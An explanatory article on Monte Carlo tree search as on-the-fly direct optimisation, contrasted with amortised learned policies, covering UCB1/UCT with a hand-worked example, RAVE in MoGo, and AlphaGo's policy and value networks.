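# Monte Carlo tree search and on-the-fly planning as direct optimisation

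## Deciding by search and deciding by a learned rule

Monte Carlo tree search is a method for choosing an action in which a computer program simulates many possible continuations from the present situation, stores the results in a growing tree, and takes the action that has come out best. It is best known from programs for Go and chess. It is a form of on-the-fly planning, in which a program starts looking for a good answer only when the problem arises. A program can also learn a rule beforehand from many past cases, then use it to return an answer at once. Some writers on artificial intelligence call the first approach direct optimisation and the second amortised optimisation.

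People often claim that direct optimisers would exactly maximise their objective if they had unlimited computing time. Whether this is true depends on what "objective", "search" and "exactly" mean, and these terms can be defined using a very small game.

### A game small enough to solve

Two players face a pile of five counters. Each in turn removes one or two, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

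The *state* of the game is the number of counters left, seen from the side of the player to move. The *actions* are "take one" and "take two". A *reward* is a number attached to an outcome, here +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the end. The *model* is the rules that determine which state follows from an action. In this game it is exact and both players know it, but in other problems a program may have to learn it. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. "Always take one" is an example of a poor policy. The *value* of a state is the total reward a player can expect from there on, which depends on how play continues. The *optimal value* assumes best play. The *objective* is the quantity the player tries to maximise, here the expected reward.

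Backward induction computes the optimal values exactly. It labels every end state with its reward and works back from there to the present position, the root. If no counters are left, the player to move has already lost, so that state has the value −1. In every other state $n$ the player picks the action that leaves the opponent worst off:

$$V(n)=\max_{a\in\{1,2\},\;a\le n}\big[-V(n-a)\big],\qquad V(0)=-1.$$

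The minus sign is there because whatever is good for the opponent is bad for the player.

| Counters left | Value for the player to move | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | none, the game is over |
| 1 | +1 | take one |
| 2 | +1 | take two |
| 3 | −1 | either, both lose |
| 4 | +1 | take one |
| 5 | +1 | take two |

The first player should therefore take two and leave three. For a single agent, with rewards along the way and with chance events, the same calculation has a slightly longer form:

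$$V^*(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big].$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $p(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability, under the model, that state $s'$ follows. An action that reaches the maximum at the root is an exact maximiser, meaning that no other action has a higher value under the given model and objective.

That last condition matters even in the toy game. Three counters have a value of −1 against an opponent who makes no mistakes. If the opponent in the model moves at random, taking one counter from three wins half the time, and the value rises to 0. Backward induction solves both problems exactly, but they are different problems.

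Searching the whole tree becomes difficult as the pile grows, because a pile of five can be played out in eight ways and a pile of thirty in more than 1.3 million. In this game most of those ways pass through the same few states, so thirty-one labels are enough for the larger pile. Chess and Go have far too many distinct positions to label, so tree search approximates the label at the root from a small part of the tree.

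A player can also choose moves without searching the tree. Someone who has watched many games may notice that winners leave a multiple of three, and follow that rule. Under the original rules, this player wins from the same positions as a player who searches. If the rules change so that a player may also take three counters, the player who searches runs the calculation again and, facing five, takes one and leaves four. The rule-follower takes two and leaves three, and the opponent wins by taking all three.

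### Millidge's two kinds of optimisation

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing direct vs amortized optimization* (2022) gave this difference the names that much of the later discussion uses. In direct optimisation, an agent uses its computing power to work out the best response when it meets a new situation. His classic example is Monte Carlo tree search, where the program builds the tree while deciding a single move. In amortised optimisation, an agent learns a function, usually a neural network, from a dataset of problems and successful solutions. The function maps a problem straight to a solution, so a new problem takes one evaluation.

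The distinction comes from variational inference, a branch of statistics. A statistician has a data point $x$ and wants the posterior, the probability distribution of some hidden quantity given $x$. Computing it exactly is usually impractical, so she chooses a simple family of distributions and looks for the member closest to the posterior. She can run that search afresh for each data point or train one network that maps any data point to the parameters of a suitable distribution. In *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, Amos (2022) traces the word "amortised" to this field, where it means that the computation spent on optimisation is spread over many cases. Amos reports that, for one image model trained on handwritten digits, the learned function handles a batch of 1,024 such problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds.

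Millidge writes the two objectives in the notation of that field. With one correction of sign, they are

$$\theta^*_{\text{direct}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathrm{KL}\big[q(\theta;x)\,\|\,p(x,\theta)\big]$$

$$\theta^*_{\text{amortised}}=\arg\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{p(D)}\big[\mathcal{L}(\theta^*,f_\phi(x))\big].$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The first line is a search for the best parameters $\theta$ for one data point. In the second line, $f_\phi$ is the learned function, $D$ is a dataset of data points paired with their solutions $\theta^*$, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ penalises the distance between a stored solution and a predicted one. The second search runs over $\phi$, the settings of the function, and finishes before the new case arrives.

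Stored solutions are not strictly necessary. Amos distinguishes training on known solutions from training on the objective itself, where the learner scores each prediction by how well it does. Either way there is a price, which *Meta-Amortized Variational Inference and Learning* (2019) traces to moving the maximum outside the average. For an objective $J$,

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\max_{\theta}J(\theta;x)\big]\;\ge\;\max_{\phi}\mathbb{E}_x\big[J(f_\phi(x);x)\big].$$

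The difference between the two sides is the amortisation gap. In the game with the counters, suppose a learned rule chooses only the first move and must take the same number from every pile, and both players play perfectly after that. Piles of four and five turn up equally often. Taking one first wins from four and loses from five, an average of 0. Taking two first loses from four and wins from five, also an average of 0. Choosing separately for each pile wins from both, an average of 1. A richer family of rules would close the gap here, but in statistical inference that is not always possible. Margossian and Blei (2023), in *Amortized Variational Inference*, prove that a learned function can match the case-by-case optimum for a broad class of models they call simple hierarchical models. For hidden Markov models, which describe sequences with an unobserved state that changes from step to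 step, they show that the gap can remain however good the function is.

In a longer version of the post, *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge also compares the two optimisers as computing power grows without bound. The direct optimiser "will simply find the optimal solution to the problem". The amortised optimiser arrives at the Bayes-optimal posterior over solutions given its data, which is the best estimate of what solutions look like that its examples allow. He illustrates this with a language model asked for a textbook from 2100. More computing power makes the model better at predicting text like its training text, which contains only present-day guesses at such a book.

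A reader replied that the contrast depends on how the extra computation is used. An agent that learns by acting could use it to gather more experience, and unlimited experience might cover every outcome that a search would have found. The toy game supports this point, because a programmer could run backward induction for every pile up to thirty and store the best moves. The stored table would be an amortised policy with no error on those piles. Millidge's claim about amortised optimisation therefore holds for a fixed dataset. He states his claim about direct optimisation without proof, and it needs to be tested against actual search algorithms.

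### Planning with a model and learning without one

Reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn to act from rewards, has an older distinction similar to Millidge's, between model-free and model-based methods. Model-free methods learn a policy or a value function from experience and use it to choose actions. Q-learning, for instance, learns a value for each action in each state. Model-based methods typically plan, often by model-predictive control, in which the program plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action, observes the result and plans again. Millidge places amortised optimisation with the model-free methods and direct optimisation with the model-based ones.

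In *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), an earlier and longer work, Millidge writes that the distinction maps "rather cleanly (although not perfectly)" onto the older one. One reason the match is imperfect appears in *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (2020), where Millidge, Seth and colleagues sorted algorithms in two separate ways. They asked whether an algorithm optimises afresh for each state ("iterative") or uses a learned function ("amortised"), and whether it produces a plan, meaning a whole sequence of actions, or a policy. Standard model-free learning gives amortised policies, and planning algorithms give iterative plans. But some methods from control theory compute a fresh policy for the current state, and the survey included no established algorithm for the fourth combination, a learned function from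 states to whole plans.

A model-based program does not always search when it makes a decision. It can use its model only during training, to generate practice, and afterwards act from the learned policy without looking ahead, so its decisions are amortised.

### Disputes over the definition

The first objections to Millidge's original post, *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, were about its formulas. Both use "argmax", which commenters took for a mistake because a divergence and a loss should be minimised. One commenter also objected that the first formula compares a distribution over $\theta$ with a joint distribution over $\theta$ and $x$. This is less serious than it looks, because once $x$ is fixed, the joint distribution differs from the posterior only by a constant factor, so the same approximation is best.

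The same commenter had a better objection, that Millidge describes choosing an action but his formula fits the parameters of a distribution. The commenter proposed writing direct optimisation as $g(x)=\arg\min_{y\in A}L(y)$, where $A$ is the set of actions the system can explore, which may grow with the available computing power. The amortised counterpart is $g(x)=f_{\hat\phi}(x)$, with $\hat\phi$ chosen beforehand on a dataset. Amos had already used nearly the same form for direct optimisation, $y^*(x)\in\arg\min_y f(y;x)$, which has the advantage of showing that an answer's score depends on the case $x$. His tutorial deals with continuous quantities such as the torque on a robot's joint, but the definition also applies to moves in a game.

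The variational version can still be made to fit, though it is a roundabout way to describe a chess program. Millidge and colleagues treat reward as evidence that a course of action is "optimal", so finding good actions becomes inferring a posterior over them. Their objective is the scaled expected reward plus a bonus for keeping the choice of actions spread out. As a temperature parameter goes to zero, the bonus loses its weight, leaving ordinary reward maximisation.

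A second dispute is whether the distinction is one of degree. In *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, DragonGod (2023) prefers to think of "two ends of a spectrum", since sophisticated systems, including humans, seem to mix both. But a commenter asked where amortised optimisation lies between an optimiser and a quantiliser, which picks at random among its better options instead of always taking the best. DragonGod replied that it is not on that line and is "a fundamentally different approach".

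I think these statements are compatible, because the first is about whole systems and the second about how an answer comes about.

 

Amos's definitions make the point precise. A fully amortised model never accesses the objective once training is over. A semi-amortised model does, usually in several rounds: a learned function supplies a first guess, for example, and the program then improves it by $K$ small steps,

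$$y^{t}=y^{t-1}-\alpha\nabla_y f(y^{t-1};x),\qquad t=1,\dots,K,$$

each in the direction that lowers $f$ fastest, with $\alpha$ setting the step size. At $K=0$ the objective plays no part in the decision. From $K=1$ upwards it does, and the share of the work done by direct optimisation grows with $K$. There is a sharp boundary, then, with a scale on one side of it.

A commenter on Millidge's post described a case in which the objective stays the same and only the timing of the optimisation changes. The objective comes from a reward model, a network that scores a language model's answers. A developer can train the language model until its first answer tends to score well, which amortises the search for good answers. Or the developer can leave the language model unchanged, generate many answers to each question and keep the highest-scoring one. The second method needs no further training but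 far more computation per question.

The distinction is harder to apply when nobody knows what a learned function does inside. One reader of DragonGod's post remarked that a language model set to output its most probable next word is also taking a maximum. It is, but the learned function outputs those probabilities directly, and no visible step compares what the words would lead to. Training might also produce a network that itself carries out a search, which the safety literature calls a mesa-optimiser. Millidge allows for this, though he expects the fixed number of steps in one pass through a network to make powerful search difficult there. One commenter found him overconfident about what search requires. Another replied that behaviour that looks goal-directed may come from learned heuristics without any search. Behaviour alone does not show whether a network is searching. Monte Carlo tree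 search does not raise this question, because the program's code explicitly compares alternatives.

Studying tree search requires only a narrow part of Millidge's distinction. Direct optimisation computes an answer for the case at hand by comparing alternatives under an objective at decision time, whereas amortised optimisation returns the output of a function learned earlier, without that comparison. The variational formulas and Millidge's expectations about the safety of each kind are optional. His statement about infinite compute is a separate claim about where the comparison leads if it continues forever, and whether it is true depends on how a particular algorithm allocates its simulations.

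## How Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree during one decision

The simplest way to allocate simulations is to give every move the same number. The program tries each legal move many times, finishes every game with random moves, and picks the move with the best average result. The error of this average shrinks only with the square root of the number of games. Coulom points out in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone* that a precision of 0.01 therefore takes about 10,000 games.

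Another problem with equal sampling is that it values each move as if the player will play at random afterwards. Suppose a player must choose between two moves, A and B. Move A ends the game and always gives a reward of 0.6. Move B leads to a second choice by the same player, between b1, which gives 0, and b2, which gives 1. The best plan is B followed by b2. But random play after B gives 0.5 on average, so equal sampling prefers A, and running more games makes this mistake more likely.

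Monte Carlo tree search avoids this mistake by using the results of earlier simulations to guide both the first and second choices in later ones.

### One simulation in four steps

The tree starts as a single node, the root. Every node stores $N$, the number of simulations that have passed through it, and $W$, the sum of their payoffs. The mean $W/N$ is the node's estimated value. Each simulation has four steps.

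In *selection*, the program starts at the root and moves down the stored tree. While the current node has a child for every legal action, it scores the children and moves to the one with the highest score.

In *expansion*, the program picks one untried action at the node it has reached and adds a child node for the resulting position, with both numbers set to zero.

In the *rollout*, the program plays from the new node to the end of the game using a fast, fixed policy. The simplest policy picks legal moves at random. The program does not store the positions it passes through during the rollout.

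In *backup*, the program goes back over the nodes on the path from the root to the new node. It adds one to each $N$ and the payoff of the finished game to each $W$, and leaves the rest of the tree unchanged.

For a single agent whose payoff comes at the end, the whole procedure is short:

```
function choose_action(position):
    root = new node for position, with N = 0 and W = 0
    while time remains:
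        node = root
        path = [root]

        # selection
        while node is not an end state and has no untried action:
            node = child c with the highest
                   W(c)/N(c) + sqrt(2 * ln N(node) / N(c))
            add node to path

        # expansion
        if node is not an end state:
            node = new child for one untried action, N = 0, W = 0
            add node to path

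        # rollout
        z = payoff after playing from node to the end
            with the rollout policy

        # backup
        for each n in path:
            N(n) = N(n) + 1
            W(n) = W(n) + z

    return the action at the root with the most visits
           (or with the highest mean)
```

Programs differ in how they store results and when they add nodes. Gelly and Silver (2011), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search and Rapid Action Value Estimation in Computer Go*, keep a count $N$ and a mean outcome for each action at a node. They move the mean towards each new outcome $z$ by $1/N$ of the difference, which gives the same average without storing a sum. They add one node per simulation, but mention that a program short of memory can wait for several visits before adding one. Because selection repeatedly returns to the moves that look better, the tree grows deep below those moves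 and stays shallow elsewhere.

A stronger rollout policy does not always improve the search. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a fixed policy that finds the best action in 90 per cent of states. If the policy is deterministic, it plays the same continuation from a given position every time, so any mistake in that continuation distorts the estimate in every simulation. Random variation spreads the errors out. It also distinguishes positions that most reasonable players would win from positions that only perfect play wins. A more elaborate policy is usually slower too, so the program completes fewer simulations in the time it has.

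The search must also back up simulation results to estimate each node's value. It can use the average result or the maximum of the children's values, since a node's value under best play is that of its best child. Coulom (2006), in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, compared the two on 1,500 positions of 9×9 Go, checking each estimate against a better one made with twice as many simulations. After 128 simulations, the average was too low by 3.3 points of game score because it included all the weak moves the search had tried. The maximum was too high by 37 points because, when many moves have had only a few simulations each, the one with the best result is probably the luckiest. After 262,144 simulations, both errors had fallen below one point. Coulom's program therefore started close to the average and shifted towards the value of the most-searched move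 as simulations accumulated. Most later programs kept the plain average, which also approaches the value of the best move if an ever larger share of the simulations goes through that move.

### The UCB1 rule and the reason for each term

The score in the selection step comes from the theory of bandit problems. A gambler faces several slot machines with unknown average payoffs and must decide which to play next. Playing the machine with the best record so far uses what the gambler knows (exploitation), and playing another one may reveal that its record was merely unlucky (exploration). Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006), in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, treated every node of the tree as a separate problem of this kind, with one machine for each action. They called the resulting algorithm UCT, for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". The rule they borrowed, UCB1, picks the action $a$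 with the highest value of

$$\bar{X}_a+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{s_a}}.$$

Here $\bar X_a$ is the mean payoff of action $a$ so far, $s_a$ is the number of times the program has tried it, and $t$ is the number of times the program has visited the parent node. The program tries untried actions first, which avoids division by zero.

The mean alone is not enough to choose which move to simulate next. In the A/B game, suppose the first simulation through B reaches b1 and earns 0. A's mean is 0.6 and B's is now 0, so a program that always takes the move with the higher mean never tries B again.

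The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks each time the program tries the action, because $s_a$ is in the denominator. While the program tries other actions, $\ln t$ in the numerator keeps increasing the bonus, so the program always tries the action again eventually. The logarithm grows slowly, so the program rarely tries poor actions.

The factor 2 follows from a bound on how unlucky an average can be. For $s$ independent payoffs between 0 and 1 with true mean $\mu$, Hoeffding's inequality gives

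$$P\big(\bar X\ge\mu+c\big)\le e^{-2sc^2}.$$

Putting $c=\sqrt{2\ln t/s}$ turns the right-hand side into $e^{-4\ln t}=t^{-4}$, and the same bound holds for errors in the other direction. So after ten visits to the parent, the probability that an average over a given number of tries differs from the true mean by more than the bonus is at most one in ten thousand in each direction. UCB1 scores each action optimistically, at its average plus the bonus. Trying a high-scoring action either finds a good action or gives a result that lowers its score.

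This argument assumes that payoffs come from a fixed distribution, as a slot machine's do. In a tree, the payoffs of B depend on how the program chooses between b1 and b2, and that choice improves as the search goes on. Kocsis and Szepesvári therefore write the bonus as $2C_p\sqrt{\ln t/s}$, with a constant $C_p$ large enough to allow for the changing payoffs. Setting $C_p=1/\sqrt2$ gives the UCB1 bonus. They prove that, with suitable constants, the chance of a wrong final choice goes to zero as the number of simulations grows. In practice, programmers usually tune the constant by experiment.

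Bandit theory also fits tree search imperfectly because a gambler loses money on every poor machine, while simulating a bad move only uses computing time. Coulom considers two moves whose results vary equally. If the program only had to pick the better one at the end, it should try both equally often, whatever their averages. At nodes further down, the program is estimating the position's value, so the better move should get more simulations because it influences that value more. UCB1 is a reasonable compromise between these two aims.

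### Twelve simulations by hand

The A/B game is small enough to follow the whole search. Assume that, by bad luck, the first rollout from B reaches b1, and the program later adds b1 to the tree before b2. The table shows the UCB1 scores at the root before each simulation, and its last two columns give visits and mean payoff afterwards.

| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Path and payoff | A afterwards | B afterwards |
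|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | untried | untried | A, 0.6 | 1, 0.60 | – |
| 2 | – | untried | B, rollout to b1, 0 | 1, 0.60 | 1, 0.00 |
| 3 | 1.78 | 1.18 | A, 0.6 | 2, 0.60 | 1, 0.00 |
| 4 | 1.65 | 1.48 | A, 0.6 | 3, 0.60 | 1, 0.00 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.67 | B, new node b1, 0 | 3, 0.60 | 2, 0.00 |
| 6 | 1.64 | 1.27 | A, 0.6 | 4, 0.60 | 2, 0.00 |
| 7 | 1.55 | 1.34 | A, 0.6 | 5, 0.60 | 2, 0.00 |
| 8 | 1.48 | 1.39 | A, 0.6 | 6, 0.60 | 2, 0.00 |
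| 9 | 1.43 | 1.44 | B, new node b2, 1 | 6, 0.60 | 3, 0.33 |
| 10 | 1.46 | 1.54 | B, b2, 1 | 6, 0.60 | 4, 0.50 |
| 11 | 1.48 | 1.57 | B, b2, 1 | 6, 0.60 | 5, 0.60 |
| 12 | 1.49 | 1.58 | B, b2, 1 | 6, 0.60 | 6, 0.67 |

Simulation 5 shows the effect of the bonus. The root has had four visits, so $2\ln t=2\ln 4=2.77$. Move A has been tried three times and scores $0.6+\sqrt{2.77/3}=1.56$. Move B has been tried once and scores $0+\sqrt{2.77/1}=1.67$, so the program returns to B although it has never earned anything. By bad luck, B earns 0 again. The program then visits A three more times. In simulation 9, B's score is higher again, by 1.442 to 1.433, and the program reaches b2 for the first time.

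From then on, the program selects moves at both levels. Before simulation 12, node B has had five visits. One went to b1 and three went to b2. The remaining visit was the rollout in simulation 2, which took b1 without storing a node for it. At B, b1 scores $0+\sqrt{2\ln5/1}=1.79$ and b2 scores $1+\sqrt{2\ln5/3}=2.04$, so the program takes b2.

After twelve simulations, A and B have six visits each, with means of 0.60 and 0.67. With random sampling, B's mean would have converged to 0.5. The mean of 0.67 is still well below B's true value of 1 because it includes the two early failures.

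The mean can also fall during the search. If the program continued, simulation 13 would take b2 again and raise the mean to 0.71. In simulation 14, b1's growing bonus would lead the program to choose b1 again, and the mean would drop to 0.63. Such visits become less frequent as the search goes on, but UCB1 never stops making them.

### When an opponent makes the second choice

In a two-player game, the program has to choose moves for both sides. Suppose the choice at B between b1 and b2 is made by an opponent who wants the first player's payoff to be low. A program that kept selecting the highest score at B would model the opponent as playing b2, even though that move helps the first player.

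One remedy is to record all payoffs from the first player's side and reverse the selection rule at the opponent's nodes, so that the program subtracts the bonus from the mean and takes the action with the lowest result. It subtracts the bonus because optimism for the opponent means assuming that an action may be worse for the first player than its results so far suggest. The alternative is to flip the sign of the values at every level, as the recursion for the counters game did. Each node's statistics are then recorded from the side of the player choosing there, and the same maximising rule works at every node.

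In the example, the first nine simulations stay the same. In simulation 10 the program goes to B, where both replies have had one visit. With a bonus of 1.48, b1 scores −1.48 and b2 scores −0.48, so the opponent takes b1, the lower score, and the payoff is 0. This lowers B's mean to 0.25, and the last two simulations go to A. The search ends with A at eight visits and a mean of 0.60, and B at four visits and a mean of 0.25. A is the right move when an opponent makes the second choice.

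### Stopping the search and choosing the move

The program can stop after any simulation because each backup immediately updates the root. Coulom calls this property "anytime" and contrasts it with an earlier Go program by Bruno Bouzy, which deepened its tree level by level and gained new information about the root only after finishing each level. Kocsis and Szepesvári aimed for an algorithm with a small chance of error if stopped early.

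Because the search can stop at any time, a program can easily divide its thinking time among moves. In games with ten minutes of thinking time, the version of the Go program MoGo that Gelly and Silver describe ran about 300,000 simulations per move in the opening and 20,000 in the endgame. Stopping early can still produce the wrong move, as in the A/B game, where a program that stopped after ten simulations would play A.

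When the search ends, programs commonly choose either the root action with the highest mean or the one with the most visits. Kocsis and Szepesvári use the highest mean, as do Gelly and Silver, who call their selection function once more with the exploration bonus set to zero. Many other programs use the most visits. The two methods usually agree, because the selection rule sends most simulations to the action with the best mean, but they can differ when the search stops just as one action is overtaking another. After eleven simulations of the example, both means are 0.60 and A has six visits to B's five. After twelve, the visits are equal and B has the higher mean. After thirteen, B has both the higher mean and more visits.

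The argument for counting visits is that a few lucky results can raise the mean of a little-tried move, but a move gathers many visits only if it keeps scoring well. Coulom used similar reasoning inside the tree. When the most-searched move and the highest-valued move differed, he thought it wiser not to rely on the less-searched one. A drawback of counting visits is that the totals lag when the search has just found a better move, as B's did until simulation 12.

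### What the program keeps for its next move

After the program has moved and the opponent has replied, the current position is two levels below the old root. If the tree has a node for that position, the program makes that node the new root, keeps the subtree below it, and deletes the rest. The kept statistics are still valid because they describe the same positions under the same rules.

How much of the tree survives depends on how many simulations went through the moves that were actually played. If 60 per cent of 100,000 simulations went through the program's move, and half of those went through the opponent's reply, the next search starts with 30,000 simulations. If the search had barely tried the opponent's reply, the next search starts almost from nothing. In the single-player example, a program that plays B after twelve simulations keeps the nodes for b1 and b2, which have one and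 four visits respectively, and throws away the six visits to A. A program can also keep searching while the opponent thinks.

When a program reuses its tree, part of the tree behind a given move may have been built during earlier moves. The decision is still direct optimisation, because the old statistics come from comparing alternatives in this game, and the program keeps comparing them. If the model changes between moves, for example because an agent has learned that an action works differently from what it expected, the old statistics describe a different problem and the program should discard them.

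### From adaptive sampling to MoGo

Evaluating positions by random play is older than tree search with bandit rules. Gelly and Silver credit Bruce Abramson with first showing, in 1990, that the average result of random games is a useful guide even in games without chance. Brügmann's program Gobble applied the idea to Go soon afterwards, but it played at about 25 kyu, near the bottom of the beginner ranks.

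In 2005, Chang, Fu, Hu and Marcus published adaptive multi-stage sampling, a method that uses bandit rules in a tree of sampled states. *On the Convergence Rate of MCTS for the Optimal Value Estimation* (Chang, 2024) describes how it works. At each state, the algorithm chooses an action $N$ times, using an upper confidence bound. Each time, it draws one next state from the model and repeats the procedure there, down to a fixed planning horizon $H$. The amount of computation does not depend on how many states the problem has, but it grows as $(|A|N)^H$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. With two actions, ten choices per state and a horizon of five, $(|A|N)^H$ is 3.2 million. UCT follows a single path in each simulation, so it does not have to finish a full recursion below one choice before making the next.

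Coulom presented his Go program Crazy Stone in May 2006, in the paper that gave Monte Carlo tree search its name. Chang writes that adaptive sampling inspired this work, whereas Coulom's paper says only that the two approaches are similar. Coulom was reacting mainly against programs that cut a move off permanently once its results looked poor. He warned that a move may look bad at first and turn out to have a decisive follow-up, which is the situation of B in the example. Crazy Stone gave every move some chance of selection, in proportion to

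$$u_i=\exp\!\left(-2.4\,\frac{\mu_0-\mu_i}{\sqrt{2(\sigma_0^2+\sigma_i^2)}}\right)+\varepsilon_i.$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ are the estimated value of move $i$ and the variance of that estimate, and $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0^2$ are the same quantities for the move that currently looks best. The exponential approximates the probability that move $i$ is better than that move, and the small term $\varepsilon_i$ keeps this probability above zero. Unlike UCB1, this rule picks moves at random according to their weights.

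Crazy Stone won an online tournament against eight other programs, though Coulom admitted that luck had probably played a large part because there were only six rounds. In matches of 100 games, Crazy Stone beat Bouzy's Indigo 61 per cent of the time with less thinking time. Against GNU Go, a traditional program based on patterns and hand-written rules, it won 25 per cent of games with four minutes per game, 32 per cent with eight and 36 per cent with sixteen. It won by evaluating the whole board better, but long tactical sequences caused most of its losses. It also won the gold medal for 9×9 Go at the Computer Olympiad that year.

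Kocsis and Szepesvári also published UCT in 2006, as a general planning method rather than a Go program. They reasoned that if a search can rule out half of the actions at every level of a tree of depth $D$, the work falls by a factor of $2^D$, or about a thousand at depth ten. The field lacked a way to identify poor actions early without dropping good ones, and UCB1 provided one.

MoGo, by Sylvain Gelly and others, brought UCT to Go. It combined the UCB1 rule with a simple rollout policy that reacted to the opponent's last move. If that move threatened to capture some of MoGo's stones, the policy chose a move that might save them. Otherwise it checked for a few standard shapes next to the last stone, then for a capture, and if it found neither, it moved at random. These rules were meant to produce plausible local sequences and did not need to find the best move.

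In 2007, after further improvements, MoGo became the first program to reach master level on the 9×9 board. According to Gelly and colleagues, it also became the first program to beat a professional on that board that year, in a game with ten minutes per side. The full 19×19 board remained much harder. When MoGo beat a professional there in 2008, it needed a head start of nine stones, the largest handicap. Learned networks later removed the need for this handicap. In programs such as AlphaGo, the selection rule PUCT scales the exploration bonus by the prior probability a network assigns to each move.

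### Sharing statistics between nodes with RAVE

Plain UCT estimates the value of each move separately at each node. If Black plays on a certain point in a hundred simulations, but always a few moves after a given position, those simulations add nothing to that position's estimate for playing there immediately. On a board with hundreds of legal moves, most nodes receive too few visits to rank the moves.

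Rapid action value estimation (RAVE) reuses those later moves. Gelly and Silver added this kind of estimate to UCT in MoGo in *Combining Online and Offline Knowledge in UCT*, and explained it in full in their 2011 article. For each move $a$ at a node $s$, the program keeps the ordinary mean $Q(s,a)$ over simulations that played $a$ immediately. It also keeps a second mean $\tilde Q(s,a)$ over all simulations through $s$ in which the same player made move $a$ at any later point, including in the rollout.

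Gelly and Silver illustrate the difference with six simulations and two moves. Playing $a$ immediately won neither of its two games, while playing $b$ immediately won two of three, so the ordinary means favour $b$. Simulations that played $a$ at any later time won three of five, and those that played $b$ won two of five, so the shared means favour $a$. The shared means use more of the six games to estimate each move.

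The shared mean is quick but biased, because it assumes that a move is worth about the same whenever someone plays it. This is often roughly true in Go, since a stone in one corner tends to have the same effect whatever happens in another. The assumption fails in close fighting, where one nearby stone can make a move pointless or essential. The shared mean would be useless in the game with the counters, because whether "take two" is a good move depends entirely on how many counters are left.

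The program therefore blends the two means and shifts the weight as direct evidence arrives:

$$Q_\star(s,a)=(1-\beta)\,Q(s,a)+\beta\,\tilde Q(s,a),\qquad \beta=\sqrt{\frac{k}{3N(s)+k}}.$$

The constant $k$ is the number of visits at which both means have equal weight, since $N(s)=k$ gives $\beta=\tfrac12$. With $k=1{,}000$ and only six visits, $\beta$ is 0.99, and the blended values in the example are 0.59 for $a$ and 0.40 for $b$. After 100,000 visits, $\beta$ is 0.06, so the ordinary mean has most of the weight.

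Gelly and Silver tested this version in MoGo on the 9×9 board against GNU Go, with 3,000 simulations per move and 2,300 games for each setting of $k$. MoGo won 24 per cent of its games without RAVE and between 50 and 60 per cent with it, using no extra simulations. The best results came with $k$ at 1,000 or more, so the biased estimate was at least as useful as the unbiased one even after a thousand visits.

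They later derived a weight from the errors of the two means. Let $\sigma^2$ and $\tilde\sigma^2$ be the variances of the ordinary and the shared mean, and $\tilde b$ the bias of the shared one. If the two means are independent, the expected squared error of the blend is

$$(1-\beta)^2\sigma^2+\beta^2\big(\tilde\sigma^2+\tilde b^2\big),$$

which is smallest at

$$\beta=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tilde\sigma^2+\tilde b^2}.$$

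In an even position, a win-or-loss result has a variance of about one quarter, so with $n$ direct and $\tilde n$ shared simulations the weight becomes $\tilde n/(n+\tilde n+4n\tilde n\tilde b^2)$. The independence assumption is false, as Gelly and Silver say, because the same simulations contribute to both means. The formula still improved MoGo by 80 Elo points, where a 200-point lead corresponds to winning three games in four.

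RAVE also reduced MoGo's need for deliberate exploration, and the best exploration constant in Gelly and Silver's tests was zero. They suggest that a move the program passes over at one node will often occur later in the same simulation, so its shared estimate keeps improving without an exploration bonus. They tested thoroughly only up to tens of thousands of simulations per move. With millions, they expected more nodes to rely on the ordinary mean, which only direct trials can correct, and exploration might then help again.

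## Learned networks that guide the search

RAVE gets more information from the simulations in one search, but a search of a new position still starts with empty statistics. A network trained on many earlier positions can suggest moves and estimate who is winning before any simulations have run. A program that uses such a network to guide its search combines amortised and direct optimisation.

A game with $b$ legal moves per position and $d$ moves per game has about $b^d$ possible move sequences. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, put $b$ at about 35 and $d$ at about 80 for chess, which gives roughly $10^{123}$ sequences, and at about 250 and 150 for Go, which gives roughly $10^{360}$. A *policy network* assigns a probability to each legal move, so the search can concentrate its simulations on a few moves, which reduces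 the effective $b$. A *value network* estimates the final result from a position, so the search can stop there instead of playing the game out, which reduces $d$.

### AlphaGo's networks

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that Silver and colleagues describe, trained its policy network on 30 million positions from human games on an online Go server. The network predicted the human move in 57.0 per cent of positions it had not seen, against 44.4 per cent for the best earlier system. A much simpler policy based on small patterns got 24.2 per cent right, but it chose a move in 2 microseconds, while the network took 3 milliseconds. AlphaGo used this fast policy for its rollouts.

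DeepMind then trained a copy of the policy network further by having it play against earlier versions of itself and adjusting it towards winning. This copy beat the original in more than 80 per cent of games. DeepMind used the copy's games against itself to train the value network. An earlier attempt had trained the value network on all the positions of complete human games. Successive positions differ by one stone but share one result, so the network memorised results, and its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones. With 30 million positions, each from a separate self-play game, the two errors were 0.226 and 0.234.

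In the search, AlphaGo runs the policy network once on each node it expands and stores the probabilities as priors for the moves there. It evaluates the leaf position with a mixture of the value network's estimate $v$ and the result $z$ of one rollout:

$$V(s)=(1-w)\,v(s)+w\,z.$$

With $w=1$ this is the older method of evaluating by rollouts alone, and with $w=0$ the evaluator replaces the rollout. AlphaGo was stronger than every other Go program at $w=0$, and strongest at $w=0.5$, where it won at least 95 per cent of its games against the other variants. Silver and colleagues think the two evaluations complement each other because the value network approximates the result of strong play, while the rollout gives the exact result of much weaker play.

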